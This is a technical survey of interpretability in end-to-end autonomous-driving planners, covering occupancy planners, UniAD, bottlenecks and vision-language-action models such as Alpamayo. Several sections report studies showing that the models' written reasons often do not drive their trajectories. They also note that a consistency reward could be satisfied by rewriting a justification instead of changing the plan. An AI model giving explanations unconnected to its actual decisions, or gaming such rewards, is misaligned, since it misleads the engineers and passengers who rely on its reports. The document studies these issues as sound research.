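Here $p_{k,t}$ is the highest probability that a road user of class $k$ occupies any cell under the car's outline at time $t$, and $q_{k,t}$ is the same probability for an outline enlarged by a safety margin. The car's speed is $v_t$, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are learned weights. If $b_k$ were 0.5, for example, a 4% chance that the vehicle ahead is inside the margin would add 0.4 to the cost at 20 m/s and 0.3 at 15 m/s. Other readable terms cover comfort, progress and traffic rules. An engineer can therefore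 identify the class of road user, the moment and the place that gave a trajectory a high cost.

In open-loop tests, 1.78% of this planner's trajectories collided within five seconds, compared with 5.22% for the Neural Motion Planner. Sadat and colleagues suggest that the consistent use of perception explains much of the gap, but also mention smoother predictions over time and applying penalties to the car's whole outline instead of only its centre. The new planner also made less progress along the route.

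A fairer comparison uses the same planner and changes only its input. With joint training in both cases, the collision rate was 2.21% when the input was detected objects with predicted paths, and 1.78% when it was occupancy. In a closed-loop simulation of 80 scenes with initially hidden vehicles, the rates were 18.5% and 9.8%, respectively. An object detector discards anything below its confidence threshold, whereas an occupancy grid can still give the planner a 10% probability that a space is occupied.

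This planner is still a grey box, because an opaque network computes the occupancy from lidar. Joint training also adjusts the occupancy predictions to reduce planning errors. The network could learn to predict a higher probability of occupancy on empty road where human drivers usually slow down, which would be the same kind of leakage that affects concept bottlenecks. *MP3* (2021) also had the network predict the map, so the car could drive without a stored one.

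### UniAD's chain of tasks

UniAD connects its outputs in a more complicated way. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), every module exchanges information through queries, which are vectors that collect information about one thing, such as a vehicle or a lane. Starting from bird's-eye-view features of the camera images, the system works through these tasks:

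1. It detects road users and tracks them over time.
2. It maps lanes and the drivable area.
3. It forecasts where each road user will go.
4. It predicts which cells will be occupied.
5. The planner attends to what the earlier modules have computed and outputs six waypoints, half a second apart.

UniAD's planner mostly receives queries, which are learned feature vectors, rather than the boxes and lines shown on screen. UniAD computes a vehicle's box from its query, but the same query may also encode whether the vehicle's brake lights are on. If the car brakes because of those lights, even a correct box would not show the reason. Predicted occupancy affects the plan more directly, because a final step uses it to push the planned trajectory away from occupied space.

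*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) shows how to close this gap. It replaces UniAD's planner with sixteen textbook planners that use only the outputs UniAD displays, the car's own motion and the navigation command. They combine four ways of choosing a path with four ways of choosing the speed and sideways movement along it. To choose a path, they generate candidate curves that turn as instructed and keep the one that stays longest on the predicted drivable area. According to the title, some of these planners drive better than learned ones in some cases, so the displayed outputs must contain much of what planning requires. A person could check how such a planner gets from those outputs to a driving plan, although the perception that produces them would remain opaque.

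At the other extreme, *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) trains perception, prediction and planning side by side on shared features. No module depends on another's output, so engineers can switch off the map and the object display while the car drives, which makes the system nearly three times faster. Weng and colleagues say this doesn't compromise interpretability. But if the plan is identical without the map, then the map wasn't a step in producing it and only shows what can be extracted from the shared features.

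### How to test the connection

An engineer with access to the network can trace its connections to look for any route from the sensors to the plan that bypasses the output. Two interventions can then test whether the planner uses such a route. In the braking example, the engineer could delete the vehicle ahead from the output and rerun only the planner. If the car still brakes, the planner doesn't need that output to decide. The engineer could also switch off the vehicle's brake lights in the image. If the plan changes but the output doesn't, the plan depends on something the output leaves out.

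| Output | Plan after an edit to the output | Plan after the scene changes but the output doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Motion Planner: cost volume | can change | stays the same |
| Neural Motion Planner: boxes | stays the same | can change |
| Sadat and colleagues: occupancy | can change | stays the same |
| UniAD: boxes | stays the same unless the query changes too | can change |
| PARA-Drive: map and objects | stays the same | can change |

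These entries follow from how the model's parts are connected and assume that other inputs, such as the route and the car's speed, stay fixed. The engineer has to compare the exact values, because differences too small to see on a coloured display may still change the planner's output.

For UniAD and similar systems, only an experiment can show how much the plan depends on a given query. The CADET audit of SparseDrive tested this kind of dependence by setting one object's internal row to zero and rerunning the planner. This measured the influence of everything in the row, including any information the displayed box didn't show.

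### Narrowing what the planner can see

Another approach is to limit the planner's input. PlanT, a 2022 planner for the CARLA simulator, receives a short list of vehicles and route segments instead of an image. The list gives each vehicle's position, size, heading and speed, and an attention-based network computes the path from it. Brake lights can't influence the plan because the list doesn't include them. An engineer can also remove a vehicle by deleting its entry, without painting over an image.

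A readable list doesn't guarantee that the planner chooses its path for sensible reasons, since the network between the list and the path is still opaque. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) warn that training in fixed places with similar traffic can teach a planner accidental patterns, citing PlanT 2.0, the 2025 successor to PlanT.

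*Attentional Bottleneck* builds on ChauffeurNet, a Waymo driving model, to make the network select what matters. ChauffeurNet's input is a set of top-down drawings of the road, the route, traffic lights and other road users. An attention layer weights each position, and the network then pools everything into a single vector. Because this vector can hold only limited information, training favours attention to a few important places. The bottleneck made ChauffeurNet's predicted path slightly more accurate, whereas ordinary attention made it less accurate.

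However, the road layout also reaches the planner through a separate connection that bypasses the bottleneck, because compressing the layout into the vector either spread the attention out again or made the driving worse. A bend in the road may therefore still have shaped the plan even if it is dark on the attention map.

The paper also describes a conflict between readable outputs and sparse attention. Predicting the movement of every road user helps a network learn to drive, but it requires attending to all of them, so the attention map no longer singles out those that matter for the car's own path. The researchers gave the prediction task its own attention branch, which improved both accuracy and sparsity.

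In another test, they deleted the other vehicles from a scene, and the attention moved to a stop sign. That shift is sensible, but it only shows that the explanation changed. A stronger test would also check whether the planned path changed as the attention map suggested.

Holtz and colleagues found that a narrow view can greatly improve driving. Their planner normally attends to a 100 × 100 grid of bird's-eye-view features. They hid the cells on the far left and right, then merged the rest into larger patches, and tested each version on Bench2Drive.

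| Planner's view | Patches | Routes completed successfully | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| Sides hidden | 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| Sides hidden, 2 × 2 cells merged | 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| Sides hidden, 4 × 4 cells merged | 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| Sides hidden, 5 × 5 cells merged | 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner with the full grid memorised landmarks from its training routes. Its attention often landed on distant or hidden places irrelevant to the manoeuvre. The best evidence comes from a planner already trained on the full grid. Hiding the side cells only during testing raised its success rate from 36.4% to 41.4%, so something in those cells had been making it drive worse, though the open-loop error hardly reflected this.

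The result is encouraging for grey-box design because it shows that restricting a planner's input need not make it drive worse. The 375 patches limit where the planner can get its information, but they are still rows of unnamed numbers, so a person can't tell what that information is.

### Planners without perception tasks

Readable outputs require labelled data and computing time, so engineers have begun to ask whether they still improve driving. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) described a planner that removed most of UniAD's modules and needed no hand-labelled 3D boxes. The planner beat UniAD in open-loop tests and ran 3.4 times as fast. Since then, planners with no perception tasks have come close to human scores on NAVSIM.

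| Planner | Perception outputs in training | PDM score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | objects, tracks, map, motion, occupancy | 83.4 |
| PARA-Drive | objects, tracks, map, motion, occupancy | 84.0 |
| Holtz and colleagues' BevAD | objects | 86.6 |
| ReDrive | none | 91.0 |
| NTR | none | 94.1 |
| Human drivers | | 94.8 |

*ReDrive* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces perception labels with video. It starts from a network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of videos and continues this training on driving recordings. The network then learns to plan while also learning to predict its own features for the next few frames. Engineers remove the predictor before the car drives, leaving only an image encoder and a trajectory generator. Much of the performance comes from the pretraining. An encoder pretrained on single images scored 84.4, while one pretrained on four-frame clips scored 89.9. Predicting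 future features accounted for 0.7 points of that.

*NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compresses each camera image into 16 vectors called scene tokens, which are the planner's only input from the cameras. During training, a second network reconstructs hidden parts of the image features from these tokens alone, so the tokens must retain more of the scene. On the Waymo end-to-end dataset, this raised the score based on human ratings from 7.71 to 8.00, with the same planner, data and training schedule. NTR's lead on NAVSIM is less clear because it builds on DrivoR, whose best version scored 94.6 in *Driving on Registers*.

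NTR still uses some human categories. A separate segmentation model marks vehicles, drivable areas and traffic signals in the training images, and the reconstruction concentrates on those regions. Although the finished planner never displays these objects, concentrating on them in training raised the validation score to 7.97, from 7.82 when regions were chosen at random.

The NAVSIM table shows that a planner can score highly without perception tasks, but not that the tasks are useless, because the planners also differ in their encoders, pretraining and trajectory generators. The main comparisons in *ReDrive* and *NTR* don't include the same planner with perception tasks added. *AutoE2E* (2026) drops most of UniAD's tasks, and UniAD's final position error was about five times as large as AutoE2E's on the same scenes. But only AutoE2E had trained on that dataset, so the paper rightly doesn't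 attribute the difference to the model's design.

Holtz and colleagues come closer to a controlled test. In early trials, they found no clear closed-loop benefit from UniAD's other tasks, such as mapping and occupancy, though they give no figures. They removed these tasks because they slowed the system down, but kept object detection. With more training data, their planner, BevAD, succeeded on 72.7% of Bench2Drive routes, against 16.4% for UniAD, which had learned from different demonstrations. BridgeDrive, which trained with labels for objects, maps, image regions and depth, reached 72.3%. Among the top planners on this benchmark, those with few readable outputs score about as well as those with many.

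Some evidence also supports adding more perception. In *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the 3D location of traffic lights and road signs, a task few planners include, and left the rest of each planner nearly unchanged. On nuScenes, the average error of VAD, a planner with object, map and motion outputs, fell from 0.72 to 0.63 m, and its collision rate from 0.22% to 0.17%. For Orion, a vision-language-action model, the error fell from 0.34 to 0.29 m and the collision rate from 0.37% to 0.27%. These results are open-loop, but Zhang and colleagues also report gains on Bench2Drive.

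This need not contradict Holtz and colleagues' finding. Traffic lights are small and easily lost among features that mostly describe roads and vehicles, so training the model to detect them may add information that another map of the road would not. The benefit also comes from a side branch, where detecting the lights improves the shared features without the planner having to read the detections.

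Linking the outputs more closely to the plan may also help. *UnsDrive* (2026) added a training term that requires the trajectory to agree with the predicted occupancy, which cut open-loop collisions by 46%. *UncAD* (2025) gives its planner the uncertainty of the predicted map, and had 17% fewer collisions than VAD. In that comparison, UncAD's planner could also choose from several alternative trajectories, so the map uncertainty may not explain the whole reduction.

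### What engineers lose without these outputs

Engineers who remove a side branch lose a tool for diagnosing failures, although its output never explained the plan. If a planner like PARA-Drive hit a pedestrian, investigators could run its detection branch on the recording. If a box appeared around the pedestrian, the shared features must have contained information about the pedestrian, and the planner failed to respond. A missing box would be harder to interpret, because the planner might have extracted information that the detection branch missed. With ReDrive or NTR, investigators would first have to train a new detection branch on the frozen features, using labelled data, and its output would be a post hoc explanation.

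Engineers lose more when they remove an output that the planner must read. They can no longer delete a vehicle from the occupancy grid to see whether the car holds its speed, or correct a wrong forecast and rerun the plan. Textbook planners and hand-written risk scores also need objects and maps as input, so they would require a separate perception system, which might disagree with the network driving the car.

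NTR's tokens show that a strict bottleneck doesn't solve this problem. With four cameras, the planner gets all its image information through 64 tokens, which restrict its input as tightly as PlanT's list does, but people can't read them. In the braking example, an engineer could still see that NTR scored braking above keeping speed, but would have no estimate from the planner of the vehicle's position or speed to check that score against.

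## Driving models that explain themselves in words

A vision-language-action model outputs a sentence along with its trajectory, such as "Slow down because the vehicle ahead is slower." Anyone can read this sentence, unlike NTR's 64 tokens. Engineers build these models on networks pretrained on large amounts of text and images, hoping that this general knowledge will help in situations that driving recordings rarely contain. The text could also explain the car's driving more directly than heatmaps and feature lists do, provided that different text would have made the car drive differently.

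### Where the text sits

Let $o$ be the sensor data, $r$ the written reason and $\tau$ the trajectory. In the strictest design, the model writes the reason first and computes the trajectory from the reason alone:

$$p(r, \tau \mid o) = p(r \mid o)\; p(\tau \mid r)$$

This is a bottleneck made of words. In the braking example, the brake lights of the vehicle ahead could affect the plan only through the wording of the sentence. But a short sentence can't give the position of a kerb to within 10 cm, so practical systems that write the reason first also let the trajectory depend on the sensor data:

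$$p(r, \tau \mid o) = p(r \mid o)\; p(\tau \mid r, o)$$

Training then determines how much the trajectory depends on $r$, and the answer may be not at all.

Other systems compute the text and the trajectory in parallel from shared features. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* gives OmniDrive as an example, because OmniDrive's planning component doesn't receive the generated reasoning. A model can also produce the text only after the decision, as Hosseini Azad and colleagues' network does.

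| Design | Effect on the trajectory of replacing the text |
|---|---|
| Text first, trajectory from text alone | can change it |
| Text first, trajectory from text and sensor data | can change it, or do nothing |
| Text and trajectory side by side | none |
| Text afterwards | none |

Early systems mostly added captions to driving. BDD-X, a 2018 dataset of driving videos paired with a small set of human-written explanations, was introduced with a network trained to explain the actions of a separate driving controller. DriveGPT4, introduced in 2023, used one language model both to answer questions about a driving video and to predict control signals. In the same year, the British company Wayve presented LINGO-1, which commented on driving but did not control the car. Its 2024 successor, LINGO-2, did both. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 130 methods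 that put some form of reasoning between sensor data and action, most of which use language.

### Alpamayo

Nvidia's Alpamayo family is the best documented of the current systems. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first model, which Nvidia later renamed Alpamayo 1. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns recent images from several cameras into tokens, which are vectors that a language model can process like words. The car's recent motion becomes tokens too.
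2. A language model with about 8 billion weights reads the tokens and writes a short reason, which Nvidia calls a Chain of Causation.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, generates the trajectory.

The action expert starts from random noise $a_0$ and refines it in ten steps of size $\delta = 0.1$:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, r)$$

The learned function $v$ gives the direction of each correction. The result is an acceleration and a path curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. A simple motion formula turns these values into positions. For instance, braking evenly from 20 to 15 m/s in four seconds is an acceleration of −1.25 m/s² at each of the first 40 steps.

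Since $v$ takes both $o$ and $r$, the images can influence the trajectory directly. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that at every layer the action expert can read the internal values the language model has stored for the images, the motion history and the written reason. The design does not require the action expert to use the written reason.

The training labels matter as much as the model's architecture. Nvidia's team found that many labels in earlier datasets were vague ("be cautious") or irrelevant, such as remarks about sunny weather, and that some reasons referred to events that had not yet happened. The team therefore chose moments about half a second before a human driver reacted to something. Annotators first marked what might matter in the preceding two seconds of video. They then watched the next six seconds, picked the driver's decision from a fixed list that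 included "yield" and "lane change", and wrote a reason using only the factors they had already marked. People checked about a tenth of the labels. Models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest, using the driver's recorded trajectory as an input.

This procedure yields an observer's tidy reasons for what a human driver did. The labeller knows that the driver braked and looks for a cause. A model that imitates such labels learns to write justifications that are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, without reference to its own computation.

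A later training stage, reinforcement learning, uses the model's own trajectory. The model produces several outputs for a scene, aicascoring system rates each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nvidia's team scored the quality of the reason, its agreement with the trajectory, and the trajectory. They report that this improved reasoning quality by 45%, as judged by another AI model, and agreement by 37%.

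They also report better driving than a baseline trained only on trajectories. Planning accuracy improved by up to 12% on difficult cases, and in closed-loop simulation the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Later versions improved further, according to Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet from August 2026.

| Model | Weights | Open-loop error (best of six trajectories) | Closed-loop score |
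|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The last step is small for a model more than three times the size, and the two closed-loop ranges overlap. These figures don't isolate what the written reason contributes while the car is driving, because the models also differ in training and size.

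### Contradictory reasons

One way to test whether the stated reason affects the driving is to replace it and see whether the trajectory changes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) did this for one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. It inserted five reasons that called for quite different driving, including an emergency stop for a red light, a left turn and a right turn. It also hid the camera images, the motion history or both, to see whether the text would matter more when the model had less other information.

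| Available besides the text | Alpamayo 1.5 | OpenREAD |
|---|---|---|
| Images and motion history | no effect | no effect |
| Images | no effect | no effect |
| Motion history | no effect | some effect |
| Neither | no effect | clear effect |

OpenREAD, another vision-language-action model, can evidently use the text but hardly does when it has images. When Chembu and colleagues removed the reason entirely and kept the other inputs, OpenREAD's trajectory shifted slightly and Alpamayo's did not.

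They conclude that the reasoning is decorative, but one scene and a visual comparison of plotted curves are thin evidence for that. The bottom row is also odd, because Alpamayo received only the text, with no images or motion history, and the five reasons still made no difference. Perhaps its action expert never learned to use the text. But hiding both inputs puts the model far outside its training data, so its behaviour there is weak evidence about normal driving.

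The rest of the benchmark is much larger, with 7,285 questions about which objects affect the car and what would happen if they changed. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below both the 45.8% expected from guessing and the 70.6% scored by Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model it builds on. Its score may be below chance partly because answers in the wrong format counted as wrong. Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with trajectory error (−0.1). So a model that answers questions about traffic well doesn't necessarily plan well, but this result doesn't show whether a particular reason influenced a particular plan.

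### Measuring the influence of the text

The KAIST study, the work on reasoning-action coupling cited above, comes from a university in South Korea and applies the same kind of intervention to hundreds of scenes. The researchers let each model write its reason, edited the reason, fed it back and recomputed the trajectory. Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

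$$\Delta = D(\tau_{\text{edited}}, \tau) - D(\tau_{\text{paraphrase}}, \tau)$$

$D$ is the average distance between two trajectories. The edits included deleting the reason, replacing it with meaningless filler, substituting a decision from another scene, negating the decision, and changing it to a different one, such as "nudge right" instead of "nudge left". For comparison, the researchers also blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shifts in metres.

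| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Borrowed | Negated | Rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

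Removing the text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. Both models seem to need some ordinary text in that position, more or less regardless of its content. ORION's planner receives only an internal vector from the language model, not the words themselves.

Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting the reason changes the path no more than paraphrasing it does, but substituting a contradictory reason moves the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras does. If a slow vehicle is plainly visible, an accurate sentence about it adds little, so deleting the sentence has little effect. A false sentence adds something new, and the path shifts towards what the sentence describes, or at least away from where it was.

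The 0.6 m shift is an average over the whole path, and the end point moves by about 2 m. In the braking example, the car would travel 128 m in 6.4 seconds if it kept its speed, and 106 m if it slowed to 15 m/s and stayed there, so a planner that followed a change from "keep speed" to "slow down" would move the end point by 22 m. But 2 m could be all that is needed to move to the other side of the lane. The average mixes both kinds of edit, and $D$ has no direction, so the average can't show how often the car followed the edited text.

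Both studies found that deleting the text leaves Alpamayo 1.5's path practically unchanged. They disagree about the effect of contradictory text, probably mostly because they measured it differently. Chembu and colleagues looked at one scene with a clearly visible green light. The KAIST researchers averaged over 349 recorded events, in a dataset with the model's native input format, and ran each three times. A shift of half a metre is hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long, and an average of 0.6 m may come from a minority of scenes with large shifts and many with none. The KAIST figures are the better estimate of the typical effect. In both studies, the images affect the path far more than the text does.

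The KAIST researchers also use the two Alpamayo models to compare training methods, since only version 1.5 had reinforcement learning. The comparison would suggest that rewarding agreement between text and trajectory made the text more influential. But according to Nvidia's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), version 1.5 also has a new language model, Cosmos-Reason2, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

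### Matching text is not enough

A simpler check is to compare the model's path with the direction it wrote, without changing the text. On the PhysicalAI-AV recordings, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 66 of the 74 scenes where it had written "left" or "right". Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 such scenes and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, about what a coin toss would give.

AutoVLA's text predicts the direction of travel about nine times in ten, yet replacing the text moves the path by only a few tenths of a metre. This is probably because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which both the text and the path follow. A passenger who read "turning left" before every left turn would come to trust the display, even though the words had little effect on the turn.

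Alpamayo may have done better than its result suggests. Nvidia's labelling rules define a nudge as a temporary shift within the lane, or a brief crossing of the line before returning. The KAIST researchers recorded only the side on which the path ended, 6.4 seconds later. A car that nudged right around a parked lorry and came back could end on either side, and on a bend the road's curve also affects where the path ends. A fairer test would measure the largest sideways movement relative to the lane.

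The researchers also erased the object cited in the model's explanation from the images. The new explanation never referred to the erased object as present, so the text does depend on the images. However, the planned path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's first explanation was that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the explanation changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the planned path stayed about the same.

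### Training for faithful reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried to train a closer connection between a model's stated reasoning and its driving. They distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve driving. Under their strict definition, reasoning is faithful only if overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" produces a right turn, and the images cannot restore the original plan by another route. Training for this directly is impractical, so they reward a weaker property, consistency.

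Their model writes a scene description, a justification and a decision, and then produces a trajectory. A second model, the critic Pinocchio, checks five pairs:

- the image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the trajectory
- the justification and the trajectory

For each pair $k$ it gives a probability $c_k$ that the two are consistent. Leaving out a small term for correct formatting, the reward is

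$$R = -\text{ADE} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \log c_k$$

where ADE is the average distance from the human driver's trajectory.

Suppose the model describes a slower vehicle ahead, decides to slow down, and then plans to hold 20 m/s. The critic might give 0.9 to each of the first three pairs and 0.1 to the two that involve the trajectory, so the logs of the scores sum to −4.9. If the trajectory brakes instead and all five pairs get 0.9, the sum is −0.5. But because the reward depends on agreement, whether the text or the trajectory changes to produce it, the model could also raise its score by keeping the trajectory and writing that the gap is large enough to hold speed, as long as the critic still rates this as a fair description of the scene.

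Foutter and colleagues trained on about 100,000 driving scenarios from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany.

| Training | Trajectory error | All five pairs consistent | Justification fits trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for trajectory only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward from a judge comparing reasons with reference reasons | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
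| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Compared with rewarding the trajectory alone, the critic raised consistency by 18 percentage points and trajectory error by about 4%. The increase in error is modest, but consistency was only four points higher than with the existing judge-based method.

In the second row, consistency rose by almost 16 points even though the model was not rewarded for it. If a model's explanations describe sensible driving and its trajectories become more sensible, the two will match more often even if neither depends on the other. Some of Pinocchio's gain could have the same cause. The measurement is also a problem, because Google's Gemini both supplied the labels for training the critic and graded the final models. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, but a model trained to score well with a critic that learned from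 Gemini's labels has an advantage when Gemini does the grading.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that full faithfulness requires consistency but consistency doesn't guarantee it. A consistent model may still compute its trajectory without using the text.

Their hazard test suggests that this happens. They used an image generator to add dangers such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes (31.8%) and its reasoning in 12 (18.2%), but both did so, with the reason matching the manoeuvre, in only 5 (7.6%). In at least 16 of the 21 scenes where the car reacted properly, the text did not give the right reason. The researchers highlight that the model's joint score was 1.6 times Alpamayo 1.5's, but the difference is five scenes against three.

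### Why writing reasons can still improve driving

The driving gains that Nvidia reports for Alpamayo could come from training on reasons, even if the text itself has little influence on how the model drives. Nvidia compared a model trained with reasons against one trained without them, and training on text can change a network in ways that remain when the text is removed.

A recorded trajectory shows that the driver slowed down, but not whether it was for a vehicle, a red light or a speed bump. The network has to infer the reason from many examples, unless a label such as "slow down for the speed bump" states it. To predict the words "speed bump", the language model has to represent the bump in the internal values it computes from the image. The action expert takes those same values as input. They are available at run time even if the sentence is deleted, because the model computes them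 before it generates any text.

Alpamayo's training makes this route especially plausible. The action expert's training errors don't adjust the language model's weights, so what the language model represents about the road comes from its own training, in which it learns to predict reasons and a coded version of the trajectory. The reasons would then help in the same way as the traffic-light detection that Zhang and colleagues added to existing planners.

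Tang and colleagues likewise suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as a training aid. One model in their survey, OneVL, replaces the written chain of reasoning with six internal vectors that nobody can read. It did slightly better on NAVSIM than a version that wrote its reasoning out (88.84 against 88.29), and took 4.5 seconds instead of 6.6.

Training with written reasoning doesn't always improve planning. The KAIST researchers describe an earlier study in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without it. Planning stayed strong without the reasoning, and even without images, but got worse without the other information the models received as text. Song and colleagues called the reasoning a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". Their models may have relied on simple cues in their input and so learned little from the reasoning.

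### Black box with a commentary

Nvidia advertises Alpamayo as a way to move beyond "black-box" path planning, and claims in a technical post that the model's written reasons help engineers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. The reasons can be useful leads. For example, an engineer could search thousands of recordings for the phrase "construction cones", or find cases where the text doesn't match the path.

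Diagnosis is harder for the same reasons as with boxes drawn by a side branch, and also because people find a fluent sentence more convincing than a box. If the car hits a cyclist whom the text doesn't mention, the model may still have detected the cyclist, since paths in the hazard test responded to dangers that the text left out.

A fluent explanation therefore doesn't make a model a grey box. In tests of AutoVLA, ORION and OpenREAD, the path depended little on what the text meant. Alpamayo 1.5 has the strongest case for being called a grey box, since contradictory text does change its path, but it is still close to a black box because nobody could predict from the text how the car will drive.

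The text on a car's display may not come from the network that drives it. Nvidia's published Alpamayo models run in data centres as teachers, and manufacturers use them to train smaller models that run in vehicles alongside a separate safety system. Nvidia expects the first production cars with such models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. A smaller model that learned only to copy the teacher's trajectories would generate no explanations, and an explanation that the teacher generated for the same recording would explain the teacher's plan rather than the smaller model's.

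Words could still become a real step in the driving decision. Alpamayo 2 Super can also output short commands such as "yield" or "stop", which a conventional planner can take as input. If the planner relied only on these commands to choose a manoeuvre, changing "yield" to "accelerate" would change what the car did, and the system would be a grey box in the same way as one with a concept bottleneck.

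For models that keep both routes, Tang and colleagues propose a sensible standard, that changing the relevant content of a reason should change the manoeuvre predictably and changing irrelevant content should not. In the braking example, an engineer would replace "slow down because the vehicle ahead is slower" with "keep speed because the road is clear" and check whether the car now holds 20 m/s. A planner that followed the false sentence would pass this test for faithfulness but drive too close to the vehicle ahead. This is a good reason for engineers to keep a separate route from the images to the planner.

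## Combining physical equations with neural networks

A sentence such as "slow down because the vehicle ahead is slower" does not specify how hard the car should brake. An equation can supply that number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But an equation may omit relevant factors, such as the slope of the road in a formula for following another vehicle, or tyre heating in a formula for tyre forces. Grey-box modelling, in the older engineering sense of mixing theory with data, keeps an equation for the main behaviour and adds a learned part for what the equation misses.

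### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model is one of the most widely used equations for car-following. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, set it out in 2000 to simulate traffic jams on German motorways. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the closing speed $\Delta v$ and the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead:

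$$\dot{v} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $s^*$ is the gap the driver wants. The driver's parameters are maximum acceleration $a$ (1.5 m/s² in this example), comfortable braking $b$ (2 m/s²), desired speed $v_0$ (30 m/s), time gap $T$ (1.5 s) and minimum gap $s_0$ (2 m).

In the braking example, the car does 20 m/s, the gap is 40 m and the closing speed is 5 m/s:

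$$s^* = 2 + 30 + 28.9 = 60.9 \text{ m}, \qquad \dot{v} = 1.5\,(1 - 0.198 - 2.316) = -2.27 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The car brakes because the desired gap is 60.9 m and the actual gap is only 40 m. An engineer can check this explanation by hand. If the vehicle ahead were travelling at 20 m/s, the desired gap would shrink to 32 m and the car would accelerate gently, at 0.24 m/s².

Treiber and colleagues also explain the square in the last term. A car approaching a stationary obstacle needs steady braking of $v^2/(2s)$ to stop in time. If it needs 1 m/s², half the comfortable limit, the formula gives about 0.5 m/s² and leaves harder braking for later. When the car needs 4 m/s², twice the limit, the formula gives about 8 m/s², which reduces the braking needed afterwards. This keeps simulated cars from hitting the vehicle in front, although 8 m/s² is close to the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road.

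A readable equation can still produce odd driving. In the example, steady braking at 0.31 m/s² would just avoid a collision, but candidate B brakes much harder, at 1.25 m/s², because the closing speed alone adds 28.9 m to the desired gap. A network trained on human driving could correct this.

### Where to put the network

One option is to have the network set the equation's parameters. Given a few seconds of data on a driver, the network might lower the time gap to 1.2 s, and the equation would then compute the acceleration. *Verifying Physics-Informed Neural Network Fidelity using Classical Fisher Information* (2026) describes a racing example, Deep Dynamics, in which a network estimates coefficients, such as those of the tyres, from the car's last 15 states. The equations of motion then predict the next state.

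Another option is to add a learned correction to the equation's output, which *A Physics Enhanced Residual Learning (PERL) Framework for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2023) writes as

$$f(x) = f_{\text{physics}}(x) + f_{\text{network}}(x)$$

The network learns only the part of the motion that the physical equations don't predict. According to *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning* (2025), this requires fewer weights and fewer training examples than learning the whole motion.

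Engineers can also leave the equation out of the car and use it only in training, by penalising the network for breaking it:

$$L = \sum \big(\hat{y} - y\big)^2 + \lambda \sum \big(\hat{y} - f_{\text{physics}}(x)\big)^2$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the network's output, $y$ the recorded value and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. If the network outputs −1.0 m/s² in the braking example, the penalty is $1.27^2$, or about 1.6, times $\lambda$. More general versions penalise violations of a differential equation.

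| Design | What computes the acceleration in the car | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Network sets parameters | the equation | the equation and its current parameters |
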